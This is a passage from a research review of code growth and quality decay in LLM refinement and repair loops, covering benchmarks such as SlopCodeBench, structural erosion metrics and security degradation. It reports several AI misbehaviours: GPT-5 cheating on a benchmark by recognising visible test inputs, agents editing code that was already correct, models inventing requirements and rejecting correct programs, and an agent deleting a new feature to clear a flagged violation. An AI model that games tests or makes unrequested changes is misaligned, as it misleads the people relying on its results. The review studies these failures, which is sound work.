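Arimbur compared up to five attempts in a repair loop with five independent samples, counting a problem as solved if any of the five passed. Repair solved more problems with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), the same share with Qwen3 32B (92.7%), and fewer with Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). The differences are small, and the two methods used different temperature settings, which control how varied a model's answers are. Still, this is evidence that an error message can help at least as much as starting over if the model is good enough to use it.

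The paper's conclusion that repair always uses fewer tokens is less convincing. The repair loop stopped at the first success, while sampling drew all five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed. A developer with the same tests could also stop sampling at the first success. Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of the 164 problems at its first attempt in the repair experiment. If sampling had a similar first-attempt rate and stopped at the first success, it would need at most 276 programs instead of 820. It would then use about 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for the repair loop. By the same estimate, sampling would also use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models.

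### Kadam's test with equal numbers of calls

Kadam published the broadest comparison on current models in October 2026. Kadam ran refinement loops and other techniques with limits of 4, 8 and 16 model calls per task, and counted every critique as a call. The main test used Claude Opus 5.5 and three models with downloadable weights: gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B.

Three of the methods matter most for code growth:

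- Self-Refine takes two calls per round, one for the critique and one for the revision, so a limit of four calls allows one full round after the first answer, and sixteen calls allow seven.
- The analyser loop returns up to three warnings per round from Pylint, Bandit and a third tool, Safety. It keeps a revision only if the program passes the example tests in the task and has fewer warnings than before.
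- Best-of-n sampling draws all its programs independently, discards those that fail the example tests and keeps the one with the best weighted warning score.

The table compares results under a limit of four calls with those for a single answer. Issues are maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, and complexity is the average cognitive complexity per function; lower is better for both. Claude Opus 5.5 rated quality from 1 to 5, and the score is adjusted so that length alone does not raise it. The last measure is the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with far more tests.

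| Measure | Model | Single answer | Self-Refine | Analyser loop | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 20.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 21.8 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 24.6 | 10.2 | 19.2 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 24.8 | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| Complexity | Opus 5.5 | 7.68 | 7.54 | 7.75 | 7.26 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 10.72 | 9.73 | 9.79 | 10.40 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 9.83 | 9.15 | 9.01 | 8.86 |
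| | Gemma 4 26B | 9.69 | 9.44 | 9.44 | 9.91 |
| Quality score | Opus 5.5 | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 3.55 | 3.98 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 3.74 | 4.21 | 3.94 | 4.48 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 3.96 | 4.01 | 3.84 | 4.27 |
| HumanEval+ (%) | Opus 5.5 | 96.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 98.1 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 | 81.6 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 94.0 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 89.2 | 91.3 | 84.1 | 86.4 |

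The analyser loop removed more than 60% of the issues on every model, far more than best-of-four did. But the issue count includes the warnings that drive the loop, so this measure favours it. On complexity, the loop beat best-of-four on gpt-oss-120b and lost on Opus 5.5, and the difference was within the margin of error on both Gemma models. Self-Refine had the same mixed record. Best-of-four had a higher quality score than the analyser loop on all four models, and a higher score than Self-Refine on three.

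Human raters did not confirm that difference in quality. They rated the analyser loop's programs 0.14 points below those from best-of-four, and Self-Refine's 0.16 points below, with a margin of error of about 0.26. A second model judge mostly agreed with the first, but this may only reflect preferences that models have in common. Still, neither the human raters nor the model judges rated the loops' programs above those from plain sampling.

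Neither loop made functions clearly more complex than those in the single answers. Average complexity was slightly lower in seven of the eight comparisons, but only the two reductions on gpt-oss-120b exceeded the margin of error. Refinement loops therefore don't always make code more branched. However, these loops ran for at most three rounds, and the task prompts often already named a quality requirement. A model can also lower the complexity per function by splitting functions up, as the agents in Jiang's refactoring experiment often did, while the whole program gets longer.

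For sampling, Kadam does report length, and the programs chosen by best-of-four were 2% to 13% shorter than the single answers. Each of the four candidates is a fresh attempt at the task, so any change in length must come from choosing among them. One plausible reason is that the ranking rule favours shorter programs, since longer ones have more places where an analyser can flag a problem.

With a single call, adding an instruction that named the desired quality made the programs 9% to 14% longer than those from the plain task prompt. It also raised the number of issues per 1,000 lines by 4.0 to 7.1 on all four models and barely changed complexity. With a limit of four calls, the results with the same instruction were better, but only because the extra calls were used for sampling and ranking. Comparing those results only with a single answer would have made the instruction seem responsible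 for the gain.

### Correctness and larger budgets

Accepting only revisions that passed the example tests did not fully protect correctness. On HumanEval+, the analyser loop scored 6 points below the single answer with Opus 5.5 and 10 points below it with Gemma 4 31B. Self-Refine lost 7 and 11 points with the same models. A revision can pass the few examples in a task and still break a case that only the full test suite covers.

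These losses may not carry over to new problems. HumanEval+ is old enough that the models have probably seen its solutions in training, and a model that starts at 96% has little room to improve. On problems from programming contests held after all four models were trained, no technique differed from the single answer by more than the margin of error of about six points. Losses as large as Gemma's would have exceeded that margin.

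Opus 5.5 also did worse with refinement on DeepSWE, a set of recent tasks in whole code repositories. It solved 75.2% of them in a single run, 68.5% with Self-Refine and 66.2% with the analyser loop. The other three models showed no clear change. With best-of-four sampling, Opus solved 71.9%, which is within the margin of error of its single-run result.

With 8 and 16 calls, the analyser loop still beat sampling on maintainability issues for every model, while Self-Refine never did. On both Gemma models, best-of-n solved fewer HumanEval+ problems as the number of samples increased. The ranking rule is an imperfect guide to correctness, and a larger sample creates more chances for it to select a clean but incorrect program.

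Kadam also ran 66 published techniques of many kinds on Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one beat a single answer on the qualities they targeted. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 were worse than best-of-n by more than that margin. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins.

The comparison favours sampling in one way. The methods had the same limit on calls, but the loops often stopped early and used only about 60% of their allowance, so best-of-n usually made more calls. This fairly reflects how a loop behaves when it has no warnings left to fix. The calls also differ in length, and Kadam did not match the number of tokens.

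These results don't contradict Arimbur's, because the feedback was different. Arimbur's models saw the error from the same tests that decided their score. In Kadam's main comparison, the model received its own critique or a list of style and security warnings, and no method sent a failed test back for repair. The evidence against Self-Refine and analyser loops therefore doesn't apply to giving a model a failed test.

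### When to stop and which version to keep

The simplest rule is to end the loop as soon as the tests pass. Any further improvement then needs its own goal and check, because a general request for better code would make the loop open-ended again. Some tests should be hidden from the model, since a program can pass visible tests by recognising their inputs. Kadam's review cites a benchmark built to catch such programs, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the benchmark's tasks.

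Arimbur's results support a default limit of two repair rounds for programs that keep failing. A developer could allow more for a reasoning model, or for a sequence of clear errors such as undefined names. Getting the same program again is a better signal to stop than any fixed number of rounds, because many of the failed runs in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* repeated the same program for ten attempts. Software can also detect a repeated program easily.

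After repair stops, the sensible next step is to sample a new program. This lets the model try another approach and discards the patches left by failed attempts. For weaker models, Arimbur similarly suggests repairing errors that are easy to diagnose and drawing new samples for wrong answers.

Loops that aim to improve quality also need a rule for selecting a version, because the last may not be the best. Keeping every version and choosing among them at the end requires no extra model calls. The first answer should be one of the candidates, since it was correct more often than the revised program in several of Kadam's tests. The ranking should also use a measure that did not drive the loop. If Pylint warnings guided the revisions, for instance, hidden tests and human review are better checks on the result than another run of Pylint.

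A repair loop could use length to break ties between versions that pass the same tests. Kadam's ranking rule seems to have had a mild effect of this kind without counting lines. An explicit limit on growth would be easy to add, for example by sending any repair that doubles a function's size to a person for review. Some correct repairs need that much code, so the limit works better as a warning than as a reason to reject the repair automatically.

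## Where the added code collects: long functions, branches and duplicates

A line count measures how much a program has grown, but not where. A hundred new lines can form ten short functions or all go into one already long function, making it much harder to test. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) followed coding agents that repeatedly extended their own programs. They measured how much of the complexity was concentrated in a few functions and how much of the code was wasteful or duplicated.

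### Programs that have to grow

The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent starts by writing a command-line tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and then three more languages.

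This differs from refinement on a fixed task because every checkpoint adds requirements, which makes some growth necessary. Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure shares of the code instead of totals. If a program doubles in length and the new half resembles the old, neither measure changes.

The specifications describe only the program's required external behavior, and the tests stay hidden, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The main results cover 15 models writing Python in tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Under the plain "just solve" prompt, which doesn't mention code quality, the agent must write a program that fully meets the specification and list the packages it needs.

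### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already highly complex. Each function f first gets a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has two functions. One has 36 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is 12 × 6 = 72. The other has 16 lines and a complexity of 4, so its mass is 4 × 4 = 16. Only the first exceeds the cutoff, so erosion is 72/88, or about 0.82.

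The cutoff makes the score unstable in small programs. If the longer function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0, and one more branch would raise it to 0.80.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns:

Verbosity = (lines that match a pattern or belong to a duplicate) ÷ LOC

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that match a pattern or are duplicated, and a line in both groups counts once. The researchers wrote 137 rules for the patterns, which include variables used only once and needless checks for empty lists. If a 100-line program has 30 lines that match a pattern and 15 duplicated lines, with 5 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 0.40.

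### More complex functions and more copies

Under the plain prompt, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Otherwise, each measure stayed level or fell.

The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. This is a total, so part of the increase reflects the extra features. A more informative measure is the average complexity of the most complex function in each program, which rose from 27.5, already far above McCabe's ceiling of 10, to 69.0. The agents kept adding branches to functions that were already too complex at the start.

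Duplication rose by 96%, while flagged patterns per line rose by only 0.3%. Line by line, the new code was about as wasteful as the old, but more of it copied something already in the program. Duplicates are still the smaller part of the verbosity score. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, they make up about 10% of lines on average for these 15 models. An increase from roughly 6% to 13% would fit that average and explain nearly all of the rise in verbosity.

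The lines the agents changed at a checkpoint also fell from 97% of the program's length early in a run to 30% late in it, so more of the existing structure stayed in place, good or bad. By contrast, the agents in Jiang's refactoring experiment kept splitting functions up, probably because the user had asked them to work on the structure itself. An agent asked to add a feature can put one more branch in an existing function.

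### A `main()` function that grew from 38 to 240 lines

The clearest example comes from Claude Opus 4.7 on a problem called `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Its `main()` function reads the user's command and passes it to the right part of the program. Over eight checkpoints, the function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity from 13 to 92, with an increase at every checkpoint. If all those lines are source lines, the function's mass rose about 18-fold, from 80 to 1,425. These figures describe only one function in one run.

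In the first version, Python's standard `argparse` module reads the options, and a short series of `if` and `elif` tests picks the command. By the last version, the model has replaced `argparse` with its own loop. `argparse` automatically accepts both `--role admin` and `--role=admin`, but the new loop has a separate branch for each form, and the first branch also checks for a missing value. That makes three decision points per option, or about 21 for the seven options. The model repeats this block for every option instead of moving it into a shared function.

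Much of the remaining complexity probably comes from nested tests that first identify one of seven resource types and then the command for it. The program had to get longer to support the new options and commands in the specification, but `main()` didn't need more branches. A lookup table that maps each resource and command pair to a function would need one more line per command and no new decision points.

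The model may have dropped `argparse` because the task required errors in JSON and `argparse` prints them in its own format. But changing how `argparse` reports errors takes only a few lines, so the requirement doesn't justify the duplicated branches.

### What the erosion score can and cannot detect

Erosion barely predicted failure at the next checkpoint in these runs, although it should if complex functions make a program harder to extend. Orlanski and colleagues report a correlation of −0.018 between erosion and the next pass rate, compared with −0.212 for program length. Length also predicted the next checkpoint's cost better, with a correlation of 0.502 against 0.167 for erosion. Changing the cutoff to 8 or 12, or weighting size differently, did not produce a strong link to the pass rate either.

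The share of checkpoints at which the program passed the core tests, which cover behaviour stated in the specification, fell from 64.6% to 35.5% during the runs. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed them all at only 14.8% of checkpoints. But later checkpoints also involve larger programs and more old behaviour to preserve, which could explain both the decline and length's advantage as a predictor. The harm from erosion might appear only in programs that people or agents maintain for much longer than eight checkpoints.

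An agent can also lower erosion without removing any decisions. Suppose it splits the 36-line function from the earlier example into two 18-line functions with complexities of 7 and 6. Both are below the cutoff, so erosion falls from 0.82 to 0, but the program still contains the same 11 decisions.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four models on 35 of the benchmark's problems and, in some runs, gave the agent a list of overly complex functions after each change. Erosion almost disappeared in those runs. They then recalculated erosion, counting every eligible function with only one caller as part of that caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, which suggests that most of it depended on splitting functions.

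Splitting can still be worthwhile. Total branching fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models, so the agents did simplify some of the logic. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions by two of the models and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a developer could test separately. A low erosion score means that no function holds too many branches, but the program as a whole may be just as complicated.

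### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each to estimate how quickly the code changed.

| Measure | Human repositories | Agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
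| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Share with rising erosion | 53% | 77% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 68% | 75.5% |

The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. One of them is Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. High verbosity can therefore come from how a project is organised.

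Age doesn't seem to explain the gap between the agents' new programs and the repositories, many of which were mature. Most of the repositories became more verbose, by a median of 36% between the first and last sampled commits, so comparing the agents with younger human code would probably widen the gap in verbosity. Popularity, roughly measured by GitHub stars, made little difference to erosion. Projects with fewer than 100 stars had an average erosion of 0.33, compared with 0.37 for those with at least 10,000.

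Differences in program size and type are more serious problems for the comparison. Nearly every command-line tool has a function that reads options and selects a command, and in a small program it can largely determine the score. If the two-function program gained 20 more functions like its shorter one, erosion would fall from 0.82 to 0.18 with the long function unchanged. Large repositories also contain more long functions, so their size alone doesn't guarantee a low score. Human solutions to the same specifications would still be a much better comparison.

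The verbosity rules may also be biased against agents, because the researchers based them partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. The rules may not cover bad habits that are common among people but rare in agents. Erosion doesn't have this problem because it depends only on branches and lines.

The rates are harder to interpret because they are measured per step, and the steps are very different. Per step, erosion rose five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the repositories, and verbosity rose six to seven times as fast. An agent's step is a whole checkpoint that adds new features to a small program, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits. In a project with 3,000 commits, that gap would cover about 100 of them, which might still change only a small part of the code.

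An average agent run has 5.4 checkpoints, so erosion rises by about 0.12 and verbosity by 0.06 from first to last. At the median rates, a repository with 29 sampled commits, which is close to the average, would gain about 0.15 in erosion and 0.06 in verbosity. These rough estimates suggest that an agent's program degrades about as much in one run of at most a few hours as a typical repository does over a sampled history that may span years.

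The agents' code also appears to have been heavily eroded from the start. If erosion averaged 0.68 and rose by 0.12 during a run, it began at around 0.62, still far above the human average. Repeated extension widened the gap, but most of it was already there in the first version.

Some of the human code may be AI-written, which would narrow the gap, but the effect seems small. In 321 repositories with enough commits both before and after January 2024, erosion rose by a median of 0.014.

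### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, has added newer models to its leaderboard. The table shows results from late November 2026, with GPT-5.5 from the original study for reference. Effort sets how much the model reasons, and a checkpoint is solved when the program passes all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
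|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 0.79 | 0.39 | 15.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 0.36 | 13.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 0.70 | 0.22 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
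| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.32 | 12.2% |

Erosion has improved little since GPT-5.5, and every model in the table is above the human average of 0.34. More reasoning seems to help. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 at the higher setting, though the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. It also solved three fewer of the 196 checkpoints, which could be chance. The leaderboard doesn't label the prompts, and a prompt that asks for clean code can lower both scores, so these runs may not all be strictly comparable.

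Verbosity looks better, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19. But this score depends on how the benchmark counts wasteful lines. Snorkel AI's page now gives GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.32, while an earlier version gave 0.27. The current figure matches the original study, so the newer models and the human repositories are probably on the same scale. However, the page also lists 83% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. If verbosity includes those lines, it can't be only 16%, so at least one of the two columns must measure something other than what the page describes.

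Kadam found a much clearer trend across thirteen current models. The more DeepSWE tasks a model solved, the lower its erosion on SlopCodeBench, with a correlation of −0.97. Three of the thirteen solved only 10% to 18% of the DeepSWE tasks, so the trend may largely reflect the difference between weak and strong models. The trend is less clear among the stronger models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Opus 5.5 at medium effort passed the core tests at 74% of checkpoints, more than any other entry, but its erosion was still 0.70.

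The runs by Chapados and colleagues also point to high erosion in code written by recent models. Their results imply that when the agents received no messages about code quality, final erosion was roughly 0.43 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.63 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.71 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers don't rank the models by these figures because some ran under different conditions.

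## Why rounds add more than they remove

An explanation of code growth has to cover both why the model edits code that may already be good enough and why those edits add more lines than they delete. Researchers have proposed or tested at least four causes, which are compatible with one another. Some explain only one of the two.

### A request that assumes there is something to fix

The prompt "Improve this code" discourages a model from answering that the code is fine. A model that takes the request at face value has to change something, even when the only faults left are doubtful ones.

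In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents leave finished code alone. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, and applied the developers' own fix before the agent started. The agents should then have changed nothing, except perhaps tests, comments or documentation. Across five models, agents edited the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports a smaller trial of the same design, in which four models edited working code in 60% to 90% of runs.

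The instruction made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

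Sonnet correctly treated the bug as fixed about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0%), so the gain came mainly from the explicit permission to change nothing. Extra reasoning had no significant effect. However, when the researchers applied a faulty fix instead of the correct one, the permission increased how often GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone, from 77.3% of runs with only the bug report to 93.6%.

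Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, found a similar contrast with newer models. When agents had to review correct changes and fix any problems, they edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs. When they had to fix only what an external checker reported, and it reported nothing that needed action, they made no code edits. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the trial had only five correct changes, but the difference is very large.

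Models also find faults in correct code when they only review it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge whether programs met their written requirements without running them. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it answered only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to fix any program it rejected. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%, and asking for an explanation slightly lowered the rates of two other models.

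In 14.1% of the false rejections, the main reason was a requirement that the task did not contain. These cases matter most for growth, because meeting an invented requirement usually takes new code. Jin and Chen removed many false rejections by running the original and the "fixed" program on the same tests and overturning the rejection if the fix did no better. This lowered the average false-rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

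Repeating a review raises the ratio of false alarms to real errors found. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 items, each with five planted errors. The first pass produced about two false alarms for every planted error it found. A second pass, after an exchange of questions and answers, produced about nine for every additional planted error. On one program, the false alarms included speculative performance concerns, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. Models in a refinement loop often add code for the same reasons. Only ten of the items were code. Song also counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, so some of the false alarms may have been valid.

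This is a better explanation of why a loop keeps editing than of why the program grows. A model could respond to a needless request by deleting code, and none of these studies counted lines added and removed. If the researchers used the prompts in the appendix of Javaji's paper, they told the model in every round that its code was good and the code still grew, so growth doesn't depend on the request alleging a fault. If letting the model answer "no change" in every round left the final length the same, that would cast serious doubt on needless requests as a cause of growth.

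### No task to measure the program against

Whether a program does enough depends on its task. In Javaji's memoryless loop, nothing in the later prompts showed when the program did enough. Javaji's study did not include a matching loop in which the model still had the task.

An experiment on scientific ideas by Javaji and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. The first prompt limited each idea to 100 to 200 words, but the limit was missing from Llama's input in later rounds. When asked to make an idea more novel, Llama gave a last answer more than 16 times as long as its first. At that rate, a 150-word answer would have grown to about 2,400 words. Llama might have ignored the limit even if later prompts had repeated it.

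In the same memoryless loop, Llama's accuracy on mathematics rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, while pass rates for code fell. One plausible reason is that a written math solution often restates its problem, whereas a short piece of code rarely does.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested whether clearer evidence that the work is already finished reduces needless edits. Sonnet left the finished code alone in 65.0% of runs when it had the project's version history and a ready-made test environment, and in 50.0% without them. Keeping both and adding a correct test for the bug raised the figure to 72.7%. Clearer evidence therefore helped, but Sonnet still edited the code in more than a quarter of runs even with the added test.

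Jiang's refactoring agents showed that a missing task description can't be the whole explanation. Even a visible description may not limit refactoring, since it says what a program must do and seldom how tidy it should be. If programs grew just as much when the description was repeated in every round, its absence would not be the cause.

### Tests that penalise deletion more than addition

Deleting a line can break any test that relies on it. Adding a check for an unusual input rarely breaks a test, because few tests supply that input. A loop that keeps only passing versions would therefore reject more deletions than additions. Suppose a model proposes 100 one-line additions and 100 one-line deletions, and 2% of the additions and 20% of the deletions fail a test. The loop keeps 98 additions and 80 deletions, so the program grows by 18 lines. These failure rates are invented, and no study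 in this area seems to have measured the real ones.

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models keep code that developers remove. It compared patches from five models with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that all five models solved, the patches omitted an average of 28% to 35% of the developers' deletions per task. The models usually edited the right file but removed the exact line only about half the time.

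In 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests, the model kept the old logic and added a condition or a bypass around it. At the median, these patches were 1.67 times as large as the developer's. The original tests rarely checked whether the old code was gone. Adding such a check to 34 tasks lowered the success rate of four newer models from 63.2% to 41.9%. Some of the failed patches may still have been valid repairs, because deleting the old code, as the developer did, was not always the only way to fix the bug.

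In the same study, patches that removed or replaced the old logic passed the tests 85.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for patches that built around it. This seems to count against the idea that keeping code is safer, but the models may have built around code more often on harder tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how risky a deletion is on a given task.

Models also have trouble deleting code when no test prevents it. Ebrahimi and colleagues built 200 tasks in which the only correct edit was to delete code, and the best of twelve models solved 79.0%. Explicitly telling models not to work around the deletion changed success by at most 2.5 points. Supplying the exact lines to remove helped every model they tried, by 6.5 to 31.5 points, so part of the difficulty is knowing where a deletion should end. Some models then deleted too much, which suggests poor control over deletion more than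 a tendency to avoid it.

Models don't always prefer to add code. In Wynter's main experiment, they sometimes deleted it when that removed a problem and nothing penalised the deletion. Agents worked on 25 proposed changes that contained planted violations of project rules. Without the checker, Claude Fable 5.1 got rid of the violation by removing the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, usually by deleting or emptying a newly added file. With the checker, which also flagged such deletions, it never removed the feature. When Wynter turned off the flagging of deletions, it removed the feature in 17 runs.

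But selection by tests can't explain the largest growth on record. Javaji's loop accepted every revision and gave the model no test results. Agents in SlopCodeBench also never saw the benchmark's tests, though they could write their own. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers could run the same loop twice, once accepting every revision and once accepting only revisions that pass the tests. If both programs grew at the same rate, that would suggest selection doesn't contribute to the growth.

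### Training that may reward length

Models may also have learned to write at length before any refinement loop begins. One mechanism Kadam describes is training from human feedback, in which a reward model scores answers by what people seem to prefer. Singhal and colleagues found that improvements in this score came largely from longer answers.

The other mechanism involves GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. Its original formula averages over the tokens in each answer. Other things being equal, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Zichen Liu and colleagues found that this artificially lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones.

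Both findings concern text or reasoning rather than the quality of code. Kadam, whose review covers work up to October 2026, found no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The closest result is in *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024), where better reasoning led to better code without a significant increase in complexity. But that experiment varied the quality of the reasoning, not its length.

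Model judges could also encourage code growth if developers use them to score answers in training or to choose between versions in a loop. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a preference among judges for longer text, even when the extra words add no information. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges scored code more favourably as researchers inserted more dummy functions, although a single dummy function had no clear effect. The effect of length probably depends on what the judge is asked, since Gemini's pragmatism scores fell as Claude's programs grew.

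A general bias toward length also doesn't explain the first answers in these loops well. Gemini rated Claude's first answers as highly pragmatic, and they grew only when Claude revised them. Kadam cites a comparison in which model-written code was "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions. If training causes the growth, it has probably affected how models edit more than how much they write the first time.

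Training affects deletion in at least one small model. Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion examples, about 0.7% of the tokens, to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of deletion tasks in which the model left behind code it should have deleted fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but about half of that drop was offset by other failures, mostly deleting too much. To test length bias in a similar way, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the bias removed, and run both through the same refinement loop. If the code grew equally in both, that would be evidence against length bias as a cause.

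### A simple add-and-remove model

A small calculation shows how these causes could combine. It is an illustration, not a fit to data. Suppose each round removes a fraction d of the program and adds a fixed number of lines, a. If Lₜ is the length after t rounds, then

Lₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Lₜ + a.

If each round adds a lines and removes a fraction d of the existing L lines, the length stops changing when dL equals a, or L = a/d. With 10 starting lines, a = 60 and d = 0.15, the program has about 69 lines after one round, 118 after two, 227 after five and 335 after eleven. It levels off at 400 lines, 40 times its original length.

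In this model, the program keeps changing after its length levels off. At 400 lines, each round still adds 60 lines and removes 60. That fits Javaji's experiment, in which Claude kept rewriting its programs after their average length had levelled off.

In this model, a simplification prompt could halve a by forbidding unneeded additions, or double d by asking for more deletion. Either change would lower the plateau to 200 lines, but only if the prompt applied in every round. If a single clean-up round removed half of a 400-line program while adding the usual 60 lines, the program would shrink to 260 lines, then grow back to about 372 after ten more ordinary rounds.

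Orlanski and colleagues found that prompts about code quality lowered initial erosion and verbosity but did not slow their later rise. Both measures are shares of the code rather than its length, so this result is only a loose check on the model. Still, it suggests that such prompts can improve a first draft without changing the balance between a and d in later rounds.

The calculation puts the largest increase in the first round, but Claude's averages accelerated for several turns before levelling off. This may be because longer programs get more additions, as each new function can need its own checks and comments. It may also be because programs start growing at different turns, which would make the average accelerate even if no single program did. The calculation also can't produce the later dips in Claude's averages, since under its assumptions a program that starts below the plateau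 never overshoots it.

The model also fits large programs poorly. With the same a and d, a 2,000-line program would lose 300 lines and gain 60 in the first round, but the already large application in Gricha's trial kept growing. The number of lines added must therefore depend on the project, but a model in which a and d vary freely could fit almost any curve.

### Which causes the experiments can separate

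Programs can grow without a missing task or selection by tests, but either could make them grow faster. Comparing Jiang's and Javaji's results can't show how much each condition contributes, because their experiments didn't vary the conditions one at a time and differed in models, programs and measures.

The evidence on wording is stronger, because Gloaguen and colleagues changed only the instruction. But they measured whether an agent edited the code after a single request, not how many lines it added over many rounds. An agent allowed to stop might edit less often but still add just as much with each edit.

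Prompt wording and training are especially hard to separate as explanations. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents make unnecessary changes because most of their reinforcement learning tasks required a change. If so, an instruction that allows "no change" works by counteracting a tendency learned in training, and the two explanations describe the same cause at different stages.

An experiment with eight conditions could separate the other three causes by varying, in every combination, whether the prompt includes the original task, whether it offers "no change" as an answer, and whether all revisions are accepted or only those that pass the tests. It should also count added and deleted lines separately, because a net line count can't distinguish a model that adds less from one that deletes more. Testing the effect of training would still require models that differ only in their training.

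## Effects on security

A refinement round can make a program less secure by adding code that an attacker could exploit or by removing a check that blocked an attack. Ordinary tests often miss both changes because they mostly use inputs that honest users would supply. Researchers therefore also scan and review each version for vulnerabilities.

### Ten rounds on code that started secure

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten C and Java programs that several static analysers and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. The programs did security-sensitive work, such as checking login tokens, storing passwords and building database queries. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times under each of four types of prompt, producing 400 versions, and nobody edited the code between rounds. The researchers describe the experiment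 as 40 rounds, but no program went through more than ten in a row.

Three of the four prompt types asked for a specific improvement (more features, better efficiency or better security). The fourth was open-ended, with prompts such as "Please improve this code to make it better." After each round, the researchers ran analysers on the code, reviewed it by hand and rated the severity of each flaw.

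| Prompt type | Vulnerabilities | Rated critical | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30.4%) |
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
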